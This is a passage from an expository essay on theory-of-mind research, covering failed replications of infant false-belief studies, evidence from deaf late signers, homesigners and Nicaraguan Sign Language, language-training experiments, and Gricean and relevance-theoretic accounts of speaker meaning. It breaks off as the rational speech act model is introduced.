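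Two of the original researchers later joined a much larger attempt to repeat the study. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, showed almost the same film to 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest. They excluded 70, mostly for inattention. Of the remaining 90, only 49 (54%) looked to the correct window in the second practice trial, when the woman had seen everything and the toddlers needed only to know that she wanted the ball. Like the original team, they kept only those 49 for the main analysis. In the false-belief scene, 22 of them (45%) looked to the correct side first, no better than chance.

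The practice trial matters more than the final score. It was meant to select toddlers who were predicting the woman's actions, but if toddlers look left or right roughly at random, it selects those who happened to look to the correct side. The same worry applies to the original study, where 20 of 31 toddlers passed the practice trial. If each toddler had been equally likely to look left or right, at least 20 would have passed by chance about one time in 13.

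So the replication shows that this film doesn't reliably make two-year-olds look ahead, and that the 2007 result is no longer good evidence that they attribute false beliefs. It doesn't show that they can't attribute them, because if a toddler isn't predicting anything, where she looks can't show whose record she would have used. Kampis and colleagues call their null results "uninterpretable" on this question. They also point out that adults failed to look to the correct place in one version of the task by Lu Wang and Alan Leslie. Adults surely know where a mistaken person will go, so people don't always look where they expect someone to go.

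The replication does not count against Onishi and Baillargeon's study, which used a different method, but that method also has a mixed record. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, cites a survey of 65 published and unpublished studies in which failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones, regardless of method.

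### ManyBabies 2

Researchers on both sides of the dispute then designed a new experiment together, under the name ManyBabies 2. They began with the more basic question of whether where toddlers look depends on what another person knows. In their film, one cartoon figure chases another. The one in front runs into a forked tunnel, comes out of one of two exits and hides in the box beside it. The chaser follows it into the tunnel, and while the chaser is out of sight, viewers who are thinking ahead should look at the exit where it will appear.

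According to Zimmer, the film solved the problem that had spoiled the earlier film. In a pilot study with 65 toddlers and 42 adults, 68% of the toddlers' first looks and 69% of the adults' went to the correct exit. In the main experiment, the hidden figure then moved from the first box to the second. In the knowledge condition, the chaser watched the whole time. In the ignorance condition, it saw the other figure enter the tunnel, then left and came back only when that figure was already in the second box. Viewers saw the same hiding and moving in both conditions, so those who took account of what the chaser had seen should have looked less at the exit beside the second box when the chaser was ignorant.

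Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* that the looks of 703 adults distinguished the two conditions as predicted, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not.

This null result is more informative than the one from Copenhagen and Budapest, because toddlers in the pilots had looked ahead in this kind of film. It still doesn't show that toddlers can't tell a knowledgeable person from an ignorant one. The team warned before seeing the results that a negative finding would be hard to interpret. They wanted to be able to turn the same film into a false-belief test later, so they included a change of hiding place that a simpler test of knowledge could have left out. A toddler who lost track of the events, or who looked at the hidden figure regardless of what the chaser knew, would have failed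 even if she understood what the chaser knew.

Toddlers have also shown some sensitivity to what people know in other settings. Daniela O'Neill found in 1996 that two-year-olds who needed a parent to fetch a toy pointed to it or named its location more often if the parent hadn't seen where it went. Zimmer reports that 27-month-olds distinguish between a speaker who says "know" and one who says "think", and prefer to follow the more certain one. Neither finding proves that toddlers represent knowledge as adults do, but they make it risky to treat the ManyBabies result as conclusive about what toddlers understand. The ManyBabies experiment also didn't test false beliefs, in toddlers or in adults.

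Testing more babies won't settle what their looks mean, as McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, after ten years of ManyBabies projects. Several of those projects produced null results or the opposite of what researchers had predicted. A large sample can show that two groups of looks differ, but not whether a long look expresses surprise, interest or confusion. It also doesn't make any one baby's measurements more consistent from day to day.

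### Early competence, two systems or a late change

Baillargeon, Leslie and others hold that infants already represent beliefs and that the standard task hides this ability. On their view, a three-year-old may know where Sally thinks the chocolate is, but the question makes her choose between Sally's belief and her own, and she answers with her own. Children's consistent errors fit this account as well as they fit the absence of any concept of belief, since either way the child would say "the box". The two accounts differ over what happens when the task gets easier. If children already have the ability, they should then succeed, and for a time the infant studies seemed to show this. Without the 2007 result, and with the others in doubt, the case for early competence is much weaker than it was fifteen years ago.

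Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for tracking beliefs. One develops early and is fast but limited, while the other develops later, is slow and effortful, and can handle any belief that a person can express. The fast system records which object someone last encountered and where, without representing her beliefs as such, and predicts that she will act as if the object were still there. This is enough to predict that someone who left her coat in the hall will look for it there, even if it has since been moved.

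Tracking where someone last encountered an object isn't enough to predict what they will do when they are mistaken about what the object is. Suppose a man sees a pen go into one box. He doesn't know that the pen is also a rattle, and he then hears a rattle being moved to a second box. He will look for the pen in the first box. A system that only records where he last encountered the object will predict the second box, because the pen and the rattle are the same object. Children can answer such questions correctly from about four, around the age when they pass the standard false-belief task.

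The two-systems account therefore predicts that quick, unprompted responses will track mistaken beliefs about location but not about identity. Jason Low and Joseph Watts reported this pattern in people's eye movements in 2013, but they relied on a kind of anticipatory looking that has since proved hard to replicate. Some researchers have suggested that the tasks that do replicate require only distinguishing knowledge from ignorance, which would fit a limited early system. The adults' results in ManyBabies 2 are consistent with that suggestion, but the toddlers' results are not, even though toddlers should have had such a system by that age.

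The third account, which Perner, Gopnik and Wellman have defended in different forms, is that children acquire the concept of belief at around four. The best evidence for it is that children begin to pass Sally's task, the egg-carton task and the pen-and-rattle task at about the same age, along with tasks that look quite different, such as saying that a rubber shaped like a walnut looks like a walnut but is really a rubber. Children who do well on one task also tend to do well on the rest. Results on the infant tests do not agree in this way.

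Better self-control could also explain the agreement, because all these tasks require children to set aside an answer that they know to be true. Children who are good at ignoring a distracting instruction tend to do better on false-belief tasks later, while early success on false-belief tasks predicts later self-control less well or not at all. But this correlation doesn't show whether self-control helps children acquire the concept of belief or only helps them show that they have it.

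If infants already had the same ability as older children, one might expect those who did well as infants to be ahead later. In the first experiment of *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues (2020) found no such link between children's results on tests of false belief and intention at 14 and 18 months and their results on false-belief tests at four or five. This is only weak evidence against continuity because, as McMillan and colleagues explain, an infant measure whose results vary from day to day can't predict anything well, even if the underlying ability is stable.

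Defenders of a late change also have to explain why some infants seem to succeed. Cecilia Heyes proposes that general processes of attention and memory can produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. She calls this "submentalizing", and the review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* gives involuntary shifts of attention as an example. A person turning her head might change what a baby notices and remembers, and so where the baby looks, without the baby considering what the person believes.

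The age at which children can answer questions about a false belief is well established, but it is still unclear whether they do anything like tracking beliefs before then. An earlier ability could be real but far narrower than a four-year-old's.

### When one record replaces the other

Southgate has since proposed that young infants may keep only one record. They may remember best what they have seen together with someone else, and so misremember an object as being where the other person last saw it. The host would make the same kind of mistake if she forgot carrying the coat upstairs and believed, like her guest, that it was in the hall. She would predict his movements correctly only because she shared his false belief about the coat.

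Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, tested the idea by measuring infants' pupils, which widen with surprise. They showed 97 nine-month-olds and 79 eighteen-month-olds films in which an object rolled into one hiding place while a character watched. The object then rolled to a second hiding place, sometimes after a curtain had blocked the character's view. Finally, it reappeared from either the second hiding place, where it really was, or the first.

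When the character had missed the move, the nine-month-olds' pupils widened by an average of 1.5% if the object came out of its real location and 0.1% if it came out of the old one, so they seemed more surprised to see it come out of its real location. The eighteen-month-olds showed the opposite pattern for a short time after the object reappeared, and even before it reappeared they looked mostly at its real location. By that age, infants apparently remembered the move themselves.

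The memory error didn't help the babies predict what the character would do. In separate trials where the character reached for the object, neither age group showed more surprise when the reach went against the character's false belief than when it followed it. The older infants looked ahead to the object's real location whether or not the character had seen it move. The nine-month-olds' memory for the object may have been unreliable in any case, because in the comparison trials, where the character had watched the move, they showed little surprise if the object came out of the wrong place. Tebbe and colleagues suggest that the error, if it is real, might help babies learn by concentrating on what other people attend to.

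Adults don't always keep their own view of a situation apart from someone else's. In a 2010 experiment by Dana Samson and colleagues, adults looked at a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a figure facing one wall. They took longer to say how many dots the figure could see when they could see more. They also took longer to say how many dots they themselves could see when the figure saw fewer, although the question had nothing to do with the figure. Samson's team concluded that people work out what others see without meaning to. Heyes and her colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow and found a similar delay, which suggests that anything pointing at one wall may cause the delay by drawing attention there.

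Knowledge can also distort adults' predictions in a story much like Sally's. In a 2007 study, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told students about a girl who leaves her violin in one of four containers and goes out. Her sister then moves it. Students who didn't know where it had gone gave the girl a roughly 70% chance of looking in the original container first. Students who knew it was in a container she might plausibly try put the chance nearer 60%. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment with far more people in 2014 and found a much smaller effect. Adults seldom fail such a task outright, as three-year-olds do, but they make more obvious mistakes when they have to follow a speaker's instructions quickly.

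## How children acquire their understanding of minds

By about five, most children can say that a guest who didn't see his coat being moved from the hall will look for it there. Children can't see beliefs, but they could have learned about them by watching what people do and hearing words such as "think", "know" and "forget". They could also have learned from sentences that place a thought inside a statement, such as "Grandpa thinks his coat is in the hall", and from talking with people who disagree with them, such as a brother who is sure the cat is in the garden when they are sure she is under the bed.

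In most families all of this happens at once, while the child's memory and self-control are also improving, so it is hard to tell what depends on what. Researchers have learned the most from deaf people who grew up among hearing people and had little or no language for years, although they could watch other people as much as anyone. Other researchers have taught hearing preschoolers one thing at a time, such as a new kind of sentence, and then tested whether their understanding of beliefs improved.

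### What watching can teach

In 2006 Noah Goodman and colleagues modelled a child who discovers what beliefs are from evidence about how people behave. The model compares two theories. In the simpler one, people's beliefs always match the world, so people look for an object where it actually is. In the other, beliefs also depend on what a person has seen. The model uses Bayes' rule to weigh each theory's fit to the evidence against its complexity. The simpler theory is more probable at first, but the other becomes more probable once the model has enough evidence of people acting on false beliefs.

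An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a child starts at odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the simpler theory, and that under either theory people go to the unexpected place one time in ten. If Grandpa saw everything that happened to his coat, both theories make the same prediction, so the child learns nothing about which is right from watching him fetch it. If he missed the move and goes to the hall, the chance of his doing so was 10% under the simpler theory and 90% under the second, so the odds shift towards the second by a factor of nine. After two such cases they are 81 to 20 in its favour, a probability of about 80%.

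But the child has to recognise these cases, which means noticing that Grandpa was out of the room and knowing that he wants his coat, not his hat. If doubt about his aim narrows the two theories' predictions to 40% and 60%, each case shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and she needs eight cases before the second theory becomes the more probable. Someone who tells her "Grandpa thinks his coat is still in the hall" saves her most of that work.

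A person who could only watch others should therefore learn about minds slowly, but thirty years should be long enough. Homesigners are nearly in this position. They are deaf, have no access to a spoken or signed language, and communicate with their hearing families through gestures they invent. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 26 to 35, who had an average of half a year of schooling.

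In one task, the experimenter held up pictures of a cat and a cap, back to back, and asked what each person could see. All four homesigners answered correctly. They also did as well as the comparison groups at judging how an object looks from the other side, and at remembering what a photograph showed after the scene itself had changed. The photograph task matters because a photograph, like a belief, can be out of date. But all four failed both false-belief tasks, even though the researchers had kept the language to a minimum.

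Decades of watching were enough for the homesigners to learn what others can see, but apparently not enough for them to pass a test of false belief. The second conclusion is less secure because of the results from one comparison group, hearing Nicaraguans who had spoken Spanish all their lives but had hardly been to school. They did better than the homesigners on false belief, but only at the level of chance. Gagne and Coppola accept that education may matter as well as language, and schooling may help partly by teaching people how to take a test.

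### Deaf children in hearing families

At least nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom never become fluent signers. The rest have deaf parents who sign to them from birth. If deafness itself affected children's understanding of minds, both groups should have difficulty, but if the cause is a lack of conversation, only the children of hearing parents should.

In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave two versions of Sally's task to 26 deaf Australian children with an average age of ten and a half. Only 35% passed both. The two children who had deaf signing parents did well, so Peterson and Siegal compared larger groups in 1999. Of three false-belief tasks, native signers (those with a fluent signer at home) passed an average of 2.73 and hearing preschoolers passed 2.52. Late signers, who came from hearing families, passed 1.44. They were nine years old on average,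 and their teachers rated their language about as highly as the native signers'.

One possible reason late signers do worse than native signers is that they find it hard to follow the story or the question. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal replaced much of the language with pictures and had children choose what belonged in a character's thought bubble. The late signers still did worse, even after the researchers accounted for grammar, spatial ability and self-control.

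Conversation outside the home seems to matter too. The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a comparison of Estonian native signers, who had signed at home all their lives, in two kinds of school. Those at bilingual schools, where the teachers used sign language as well as speech, did as well as hearing children. Those at schools that taught through speech and lip-reading did worse. The groups had only 11 and 13 children, the second group was about a year younger on average, and the children were not randomly assigned to schools. Still, the result suggests that children need continuing conversation as well as an early start.

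Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly, give many deaf children earlier access to speech. In one study in the review, 25 children who received implants at around their first birthday did as well as hearing children on false-belief tests. But *Theory of Mind and Parental Mental-State Talk in Children with CIs* (Pluta, Krysztofiak and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study by the same team, which found that most children with early implants passed such tests at about six, roughly eighteen months late.

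A delay might appear even before children can talk about beliefs. The review includes an eye-tracking study of ten deaf and ten hearing toddlers, with an average age of nearly two. The groups did equally well when a character knew where an object was, but the hearing toddlers did better when the character was mistaken. If this result held up, it would be important evidence that conversation affects more than children's answers to questions, but the groups were tiny, and attempts to replicate other anticipatory-looking studies have often failed.

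### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children until the late 1970s, and most deaf Nicaraguans grew up isolated from one another. A school in Managua then brought many of them together. The teachers concentrated on lip-reading and finger-spelled Spanish, with little success, but the children made up their own sign language in the playground. The first cohort created a fairly simple system. Younger children who joined later in the 1980s and afterwards learned it from them and made it much richer. Signs for mental states appeared fairly late, and older signers were slow to pick them up.

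Unlike homesigners, the first cohort therefore had a community with a shared language, but that language gave them few ways to talk about thoughts. *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) reports 2001 tests of eight signers from this cohort and ten from the second. The first-cohort signers were adults with about 25 years of social experience, and the second-cohort signers were adolescents and young adults.

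The researchers showed participants short videos about characters' mental states and asked them to describe what happened, to see which mental-state signs they used. The false-belief task required very little language because it was a story in pictures that participants finished by choosing the last picture. In the version described by Scientific American, two boys put a toy under a bed, and one moves it while the other is out of the room. The participant then chooses between a picture of the returning boy looking under the bed and one of him looking in the new place.

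The older signers used few mental-state signs and failed the false-belief task. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, reports that everyone who passed used signs for mental states, particularly "think" and "know", and came from the second cohort. These adults did worse than people several years younger, so immaturity cannot explain their failure.

Two years later, Pyers and Senghas retested most of the same people. By then many of the older signers had learned signs for mental states through contact with younger ones, and they now passed the false-belief task. The researchers concluded that learning language promotes false-belief understanding in a way that social experience alone does not.

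Tager-Flusberg calls this a conclusive demonstration that language plays a causal role, which seems too strong for a study of eighteen people that nobody could randomise. The second round of testing makes the result much more convincing than a single comparison between cohorts, but the people who talked more with younger signers may also have changed in other ways, and they had seen the task before. As Tager-Flusberg acknowledges, the study also can't show which part of language made the difference. The older signers learned new words in conversation, and probably new kinds of sentence too. When Gagne and Coppola later tested six first-cohort signers, not all of them passed, so the older signers as a group had not mastered the tasks for good.

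Morgan and Kegl, in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, studied 22 signers in Bluefields. Eleven had first encountered the language by the age of ten and the other eleven later, some as adults. The late learners were about ten years older on average and had been signing for almost as long (5.9 years compared with 7.2). In the main task, a boy feels a pull on his fishing line, and the participant lifts a flap to see that he has hooked an old boot. The participant then chooses a picture for the boy's thought bubble. To pass, participants had to answer correctly on all four stories of this kind, some about true beliefs and some about false ones. Ten of the eleven early learners passed, and the late learners did much worse.

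Participants also retold a silent cartoon about a man who is tempted to keep banknotes that a rich woman has dropped. Morgan and Kegl counted facial expressions and acting-out as descriptions of mental states if the signer added something to what the cartoon showed. Late learners could still describe what the man was thinking and feeling, although early learners did better on this task too.

The two Nicaraguan studies are hard to reconcile. In Managua, the use of mental-state signs distinguished people who passed false-belief tests from those who failed. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (Begby, 2023) reports that in Bluefields, both groups referred to beliefs, desires and decisions about equally often. Morgan and Kegl concluded that lack of language before ten can do lasting harm to false-belief reasoning, whereas Pyers and Senghas saw adults improve. Both could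 be right, because the first cohort had learned their simple language young. The six whom Gagne and Coppola tested had started learning it between the ages of two and five. Some early language may make it easier to learn about beliefs later, though these groups are too small to establish that. Begby also cites a 2019 study in which false-belief scores were unrelated to when people had started signing or how long they had signed.

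### Hearing about thoughts

Among hearing children, those who hear more talk about thoughts tend to understand minds better later. In *Mothers' cognitive references to 2-year-olds predict theory of mind*, researchers recorded 105 mothers with their children. The more a mother talked about thinking and knowing when her child was two, the better the child did on false-belief tasks at six. Among the 77 children tested again at ten, the same was true for stories about more complicated social situations. The link remained after the researchers allowed for how much the mother talked overall and for the child's own language and false-belief scores at three.

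The link between a mother's talk and her child's understanding of minds could also arise because they share genes, or because a child who is curious about minds gets more answers. In a study by Pluta and colleagues of 39 children with cochlear implants and 52 hearing children, those with implants had higher theory-of-mind scores if their parents talked more about emotions while reading a storybook. The hearing children showed no such link, perhaps because talk matters more to a child who overhears less of it. However, the scores came from parent questionnaires, and a parent who often talks about feelings may also be quicker to notice that a child understands them.

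In a 2004 experiment, Joan Peskin and Janet Astington had two groups of four-year-olds hear many picture books over several weeks. For one group, they had rewritten the books to include many words such as "think" and "know". The other group heard versions without those words and had to work out what the characters thought from the pictures and the plot. The first group later used more mental-state words, but the second group did better at explaining false beliefs. Hearing the words may do little for children's understanding of minds if they don't need to consider what somebody thinks.

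### Sentences that contain a thought

The psychologist Jill de Villiers argues that children use complements to represent a false thought as belonging to somebody else. A complement is a clause that gives the content of what someone thinks or says, and it can be false without making the whole sentence false. "Grandpa thinks his coat is in the hall" can be true when the coat is upstairs, whereas "Grandpa left after he found his coat" can't be true unless he found it. De Villiers suggests that children learn much of this structure from the verb "say", because they can hear what a person said and check it against the facts.

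To test whether children understand complements, an experimenter tells them that a woman said she had found her slipper, but that it was really a mouse, and asks, "What did the woman say she found?" Three-year-olds usually answer "a mouse", although the right answer is in the story and they don't have to work out what anyone was thinking. Four- and five-year-olds say "her slipper".

Training studies provide the best evidence that learning sentences that report people's thoughts or words helps children understand false beliefs. In 2003 Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained three groups of preschoolers who were failing false-belief tasks. One group practised false-belief tasks, another practised sentences about what someone had said, and the third practised relative clauses (as in "the boy who has red hair"), which are grammatically complex but don't report anyone's thoughts or words.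 The group that practised sentences with "said" improved at false-belief tasks, although their training had never mentioned beliefs. The group that practised false-belief tasks improved at those but not at sentences with "said", and the group that practised relative clauses improved at neither.

In the same year, Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello ran a larger experiment with German three-year-olds, using deceptive objects such as a pen that looked like a flower. Children who saw what the objects really were, but heard hardly any talk about them, did not improve at false-belief tasks. Children improved if an adult talked with them about what each object seemed to be and what it was, even without complements. They also improved if they practised complements without the deceptive objects. Those who had both kinds of training improved most.

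This experiment comes closest of these to testing the effect of talking with someone who disagrees. The adult first agreed that the object was a flower and then showed that it could write, which gave the child two descriptions to reconcile. But the child and the adult didn't hold opposing views, and few studies have separated the effect of real disagreement from that of other features of conversation.

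Preschoolers in these experiments were close to the age at which they would have passed anyway, so training may have sped up a change that was about to happen. Self-control could also explain why children with better language do well on these tasks. de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, tried to separate the effects of language and self-control by testing 258 children aged three to five repeatedly over several months. At the first session, vocabulary, understanding of complements and inhibitory control (the ability to suppress a tempting response) all contributed to false-belief scores. At the last session, understanding of complements made the main direct contribution, while earlier vocabulary and inhibitory control contributed indirectly.

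This supports a special role for complements, but the slipper question closely resembles a false-belief task, because in both the child must say something that doesn't match reality. Two studies avoided this problem by removing the conflict from the complement test. De Villiers and de Villiers report that the link with false belief disappeared in the Dutch study but remained in the English one.

Languages also differ in how they mark complements. Cantonese barely marks them, and in a large Hong Kong study children still did poorly on the complement test at six, but complements did not seem to be a prerequisite for understanding false beliefs. In Mandarin, training children on complements with verbs like "say" improved their false-belief scores. Complements appear to help children understand belief, but the Cantonese results suggest that children can also come to understand it in other ways.

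### Whether failing the test means lacking the ability

The philosopher Begby thinks researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from deaf late learners' failures on laboratory tests of theory of mind. Psychologists describe theory of mind as vital to everyday life and essential for communication, so late signers and homesigners should have obvious trouble with other people if they lack it. But the same studies describe both groups as sociable, with ordinary friendships and family lives, and several recruited only children who were socially responsive. Begby argues that when a laboratory test conflicts this badly with everyday behaviour, researchers should doubt the test.

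Begby also points out that homesigners get a person's attention before gesturing, keep to a fairly small set of stable gestures that others can learn, and repeat or change a gesture when it isn't understood. He compares them with autistic people who have difficulty noticing whether a listener has followed them. He thinks the homesigners' skill would be hard to explain without supposing that they attribute thoughts and wishes to others.

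Begby's case against the tests is strongest where the hearing adults scored at chance. They could presumably understand mistakes as children, and it is hard to believe that they lost this ability while working, trading and bringing up families. Begby also finds it suspicious that the homesigners did worse than chance. That result is less strange than it looks, because young three-year-olds, who go by where the object really is, also do worse than chance.

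The homesigners' everyday skill doesn't show that they can reason about false beliefs, though. A homesigner who repeats a gesture for a puzzled neighbour needs to see that the neighbour hasn't understood. One who tells a woman where her glasses are needs to know that she wants them and doesn't know where they are. Neither case requires predicting what someone will do because of a mistaken belief. Homesigners could be good at recognising aims, attention and ignorance but find such predictions hard, which would explain both their social lives and their test scores. If so, Begby is right that they do not lack a theory of mind, but the tests may still have detected a real difficulty with false beliefs.

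Researchers have also used brain imaging to look for effects of late language exposure. In *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020) studied 33 children aged 4 to 12, all fluent in American Sign Language. Twelve had been exposed to it late, with delays of up to seven years. The researchers focused on the right temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain that in adults responds strongly to stories about beliefs and desires and much less to other facts about people. In young children it responds to both, and it becomes more selective as they grow.

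In the scanner, the children watched signed stories about mental states, about people's appearance and relationships, and about physical events. The region was less selective for mental states in children who had learned to sign later. Their responses looked like those of younger children with a similar amount of language experience. Richardson and colleagues conclude that early language may help this region specialise, as experience of print helps another part of the brain specialise in written words.

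The children's test results were much closer. The late starters answered 80% of the signed false-belief questions correctly and the native signers 82%. On the whole signed test, which also covered emotions, lies, sarcasm and moral judgement, longer delays went with lower scores, and the late starters averaged 75% and the native signers 83%. There was no reliable difference on the version with very little language. A false-belief test alone would therefore not have shown this effect of late language. It is unclear what less selectivity means for these children's dealings with other people. A comparison across the whole brain found no difference between the groups.

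### What the accounts predict for someone without conversation

The main accounts of how people understand one another make different predictions about someone who can see other people but has hardly ever talked with them.

| Account | Prediction for a learner without conversation |
|---|---|
| Innate mechanism | Has the concept of belief at the usual age, but may fail tests that need language or practice |
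| Theory revision | Learns late but in the usual order, and improves when more evidence arrives |
| Simulation | Understands others by imagining their situation, and has trouble only when it is hard to imagine |
| Cultural learning | Recognises aims and perhaps ignorance, but can't reason explicitly about beliefs until others teach it |

The failures on picture tasks are hard to explain if the mechanism is innate, as Leslie holds, because those tasks need so little language. Defenders of this view can reply that people who have the concept may still be slow to use it. Roby and Scott (2016) argue something similar in *Think Fast! Mental-state Language is Related to the Speed of False-belief Reasoning*, after finding a link between mental-state language and speed in adults. Slowness could explain why a child deprived of conversation is late to pass. It is a less convincing explanation for adults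 in Managua who had as long as they liked to choose a picture and still chose the wrong one. Tager-Flusberg thought they would pass an eye-tracking test, which might have shown that they expected the boy to look under the bed, but she knew of nobody who had tried one.

Simulation theory predicts that homesigners would have had less trouble than researchers found. Homesigners make decisions of their own, and they could imagine how an object looked from someone else's chair. If they could also imagine not having seen the toy move, they should have chosen the right picture. A simulation theorist might answer that setting aside something one knows is harder than imagining a different view. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why learning signs for "think" and "know" should make setting knowledge aside easier.

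Theory revision better explains the evidence from deaf signers. In 2005 Peterson, Wellman and David Liu found that late-signing deaf children pass the standard series of tasks, from different desires to hidden emotions, in the same order as hearing children but years later, as one would expect of learners who are short of evidence. The older signers in Managua improved when they had more evidence. The homesigners are the hardest case for this account, because they had decades of other people's mistakes to learn from. Supporters of theory revision can reply that behaviour alone is weak evidence, as in the example of Grandpa and his hat, but they then have to accept that children get much of their useful evidence from what people tell them.

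Heyes, who compares understanding minds to reading print, proposed with Chris Frith in 2014 that babies inherit only a basic ability to anticipate what people will do. They argued that adults teach children to reason explicitly about beliefs by talking to them about what people think, and that children who are never taught this don't learn it. The homesigners' results and the late change in Managua fit this proposal. The comparison with reading would also suggest a brain region that specialises with experience, as one does for print.

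Twin studies give only weak support to the proposal that this mechanism is innate, because they measure why children differ from one another, and a mechanism that every child shared would not make them differ. Their results have also varied. In 1999 Claire Hughes and Alexandra Cutting tested 119 pairs of three-year-old twins and attributed about two thirds of the differences in their theory-of-mind scores to genes. When Hughes and colleagues tested 1,116 pairs of five-year-olds in 2005, environment explained most of the differences and genes very little. The 2005 study deserves more weight because it was much larger.

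The training experiments are harder to reconcile with the comparison to print. Learning to read takes years, but a few sessions on what a doll said improved preschoolers' false-belief scores, so the children must already have known a good deal. The second cohort in Managua fits the comparison even less well. These children learned to sign mainly from older children who seldom used signs for thinking, and they shared little language with the hearing adults around them. Yet they came to use such signs and passed the false-belief task. They seem to have worked out much of what they knew about beliefs by signing with one another.

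## Working out what a speaker means

Anyone who learns about minds through conversation, as the younger signers in Managua seem to have done, has to work out what other people mean. On the best-known account of meaning, this involves recognising their intentions. If that is right, children need some understanding of minds before conversation can teach them more, though how much depends on what it takes to understand a speaker.

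### Telling someone and letting them find out

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) contrasted two uses of the word "mean". Spots can mean measles, but only if the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken and there are seats left. Grice wanted to explain the second use, which depends on what somebody intends.

Telling someone something takes more than intending to make them believe it. A murderer might leave another man's handkerchief at the scene so that the detective will suspect its owner, but he wouldn't be telling the detective anything, and his plan would work only if he hid his intention. Making the intention obvious isn't enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead. But the head would convince her whatever she thought about Herod's intentions,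 so he has let her know without telling her.

Grice identified what was missing by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A husband who is shown a photograph of his wife with another man will become suspicious, just as he would if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he thinks the person who drew it was trying to tell him something rather than just doodling. On Grice's analysis, someone means something by an action if she intends it to affect an audience through their recognition of that intention. The recognition must also give them a reason to respond, so a grunt wouldn't mean anything if a man just blushed helplessly whenever he recognised it.

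In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) describe a guest who hopes her host will notice her empty glass. If she quietly leaves it where he will see it, she isn't communicating in Grice's sense, but if she catches his eye and waves it, she is. The host can also conclude more from the wave, which suggests that she would like another drink, not just that she might.

### How an answer conveys more than it says

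A speaker's words often give only part of what she means. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) called the unsaid part an implicature and tried to explain how listeners recover it. He proposed that people normally expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point, which he called the cooperative principle. He divided this principle into four kinds of maxim and compared each with what people expect of someone helping them with a job.

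| Maxims | What a listener expects from a speaker | What people expect from a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | As much information as the conversation needs, and no more | Four screws when the job takes four |
| Quality | Nothing she believes to be false or has too little evidence for | Sugar for the cake, not salt |
| Relation | Something relevant | An oven cloth when the cake is ready, not while someone is mixing it |
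| Manner | Clarity, brevity and order | To make it clear what she is doing and get on with it |

In one of Grice's examples, a man standing beside his stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. She answers, "There is a garage round the corner." He can work out the rest as follows:

1. She has said that there is a garage nearby. She hasn't said that it is open or that it has petrol to sell.
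2. He has no reason to think that she isn't trying to give a useful answer.
3. If she thought the garage was shut, her remark would have nothing to do with his problem. So she must think that it is open, or at least that it may be, and that it sells petrol.
4. She knows that he can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him thinking it.
5. So she means him to think that he can probably get petrol there.

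The passer-by could have cancelled this implicature without contradicting herself by adding "but it shuts at six". If the garage turns out to be shut, what she said is still true, although the driver may feel misled. Grice accepted that listeners often grasp an implicature intuitively. He required only that an argument like this one could replace the intuition, so the five steps needn't describe the driver's actual reasoning.

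Some implicatures depend on a speaker seeming to break a maxim. Suppose two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the first person needs to know, so he infers that the other doesn't know the town. A teacher who writes a reference for a philosophy job and mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance also says too little. But the teacher must know more, so the reader infers that the teacher thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy and doesn't want to write it down. Both speakers give less information than the maxim of Quantity calls for, but the conclusions differ because the teacher can be assumed to know the missing information.

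Grice's word "cooperative" can mislead readers. Davies (2000) points out that Grice never claimed conversation was cooperative in the dictionary sense, and the teacher's letter doesn't help the candidate. Grice's simple explanation for why people follow the maxims was that they learned to as children and have kept the habit. He hoped to show that following them was also rational, but wasn't sure he could.

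Sperber and Wilson think listeners need only one expectation, that a remark will be relevant. The more worthwhile conclusions a remark lets someone draw, and the less effort it takes to process, the more relevant it is. If Mary is allergic to chicken and asks what is for dinner, "chicken" is more relevant than "meat", because it tells her more, and more relevant than "either chicken or 72 minus 26 is not 46", which tells her the same thing but makes her do a sum. Anyone who openly asks for attention implies that listening will be worth the effort, so the listener tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough. Wilson and Sperber think this also explains deliberate silences better than Grice does, because a silence can communicate that someone is unwilling to answer, whereas Grice assumes that a cooperative speaker is willing. Levinson (1989),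 in *A review of Relevance*, called the book that introduced the theory "bold and highly controversial". The theory's measure of relevance is deliberately comparative, so it often can't predict how strongly a listener will favour one interpretation over another.

### The blue square and the blue circle

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, does make numerical predictions. It applies inverse planning to speech by treating the choice of words as the action. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its three layers. In the formulas below, s is what the speaker might be talking about and u is what she says:

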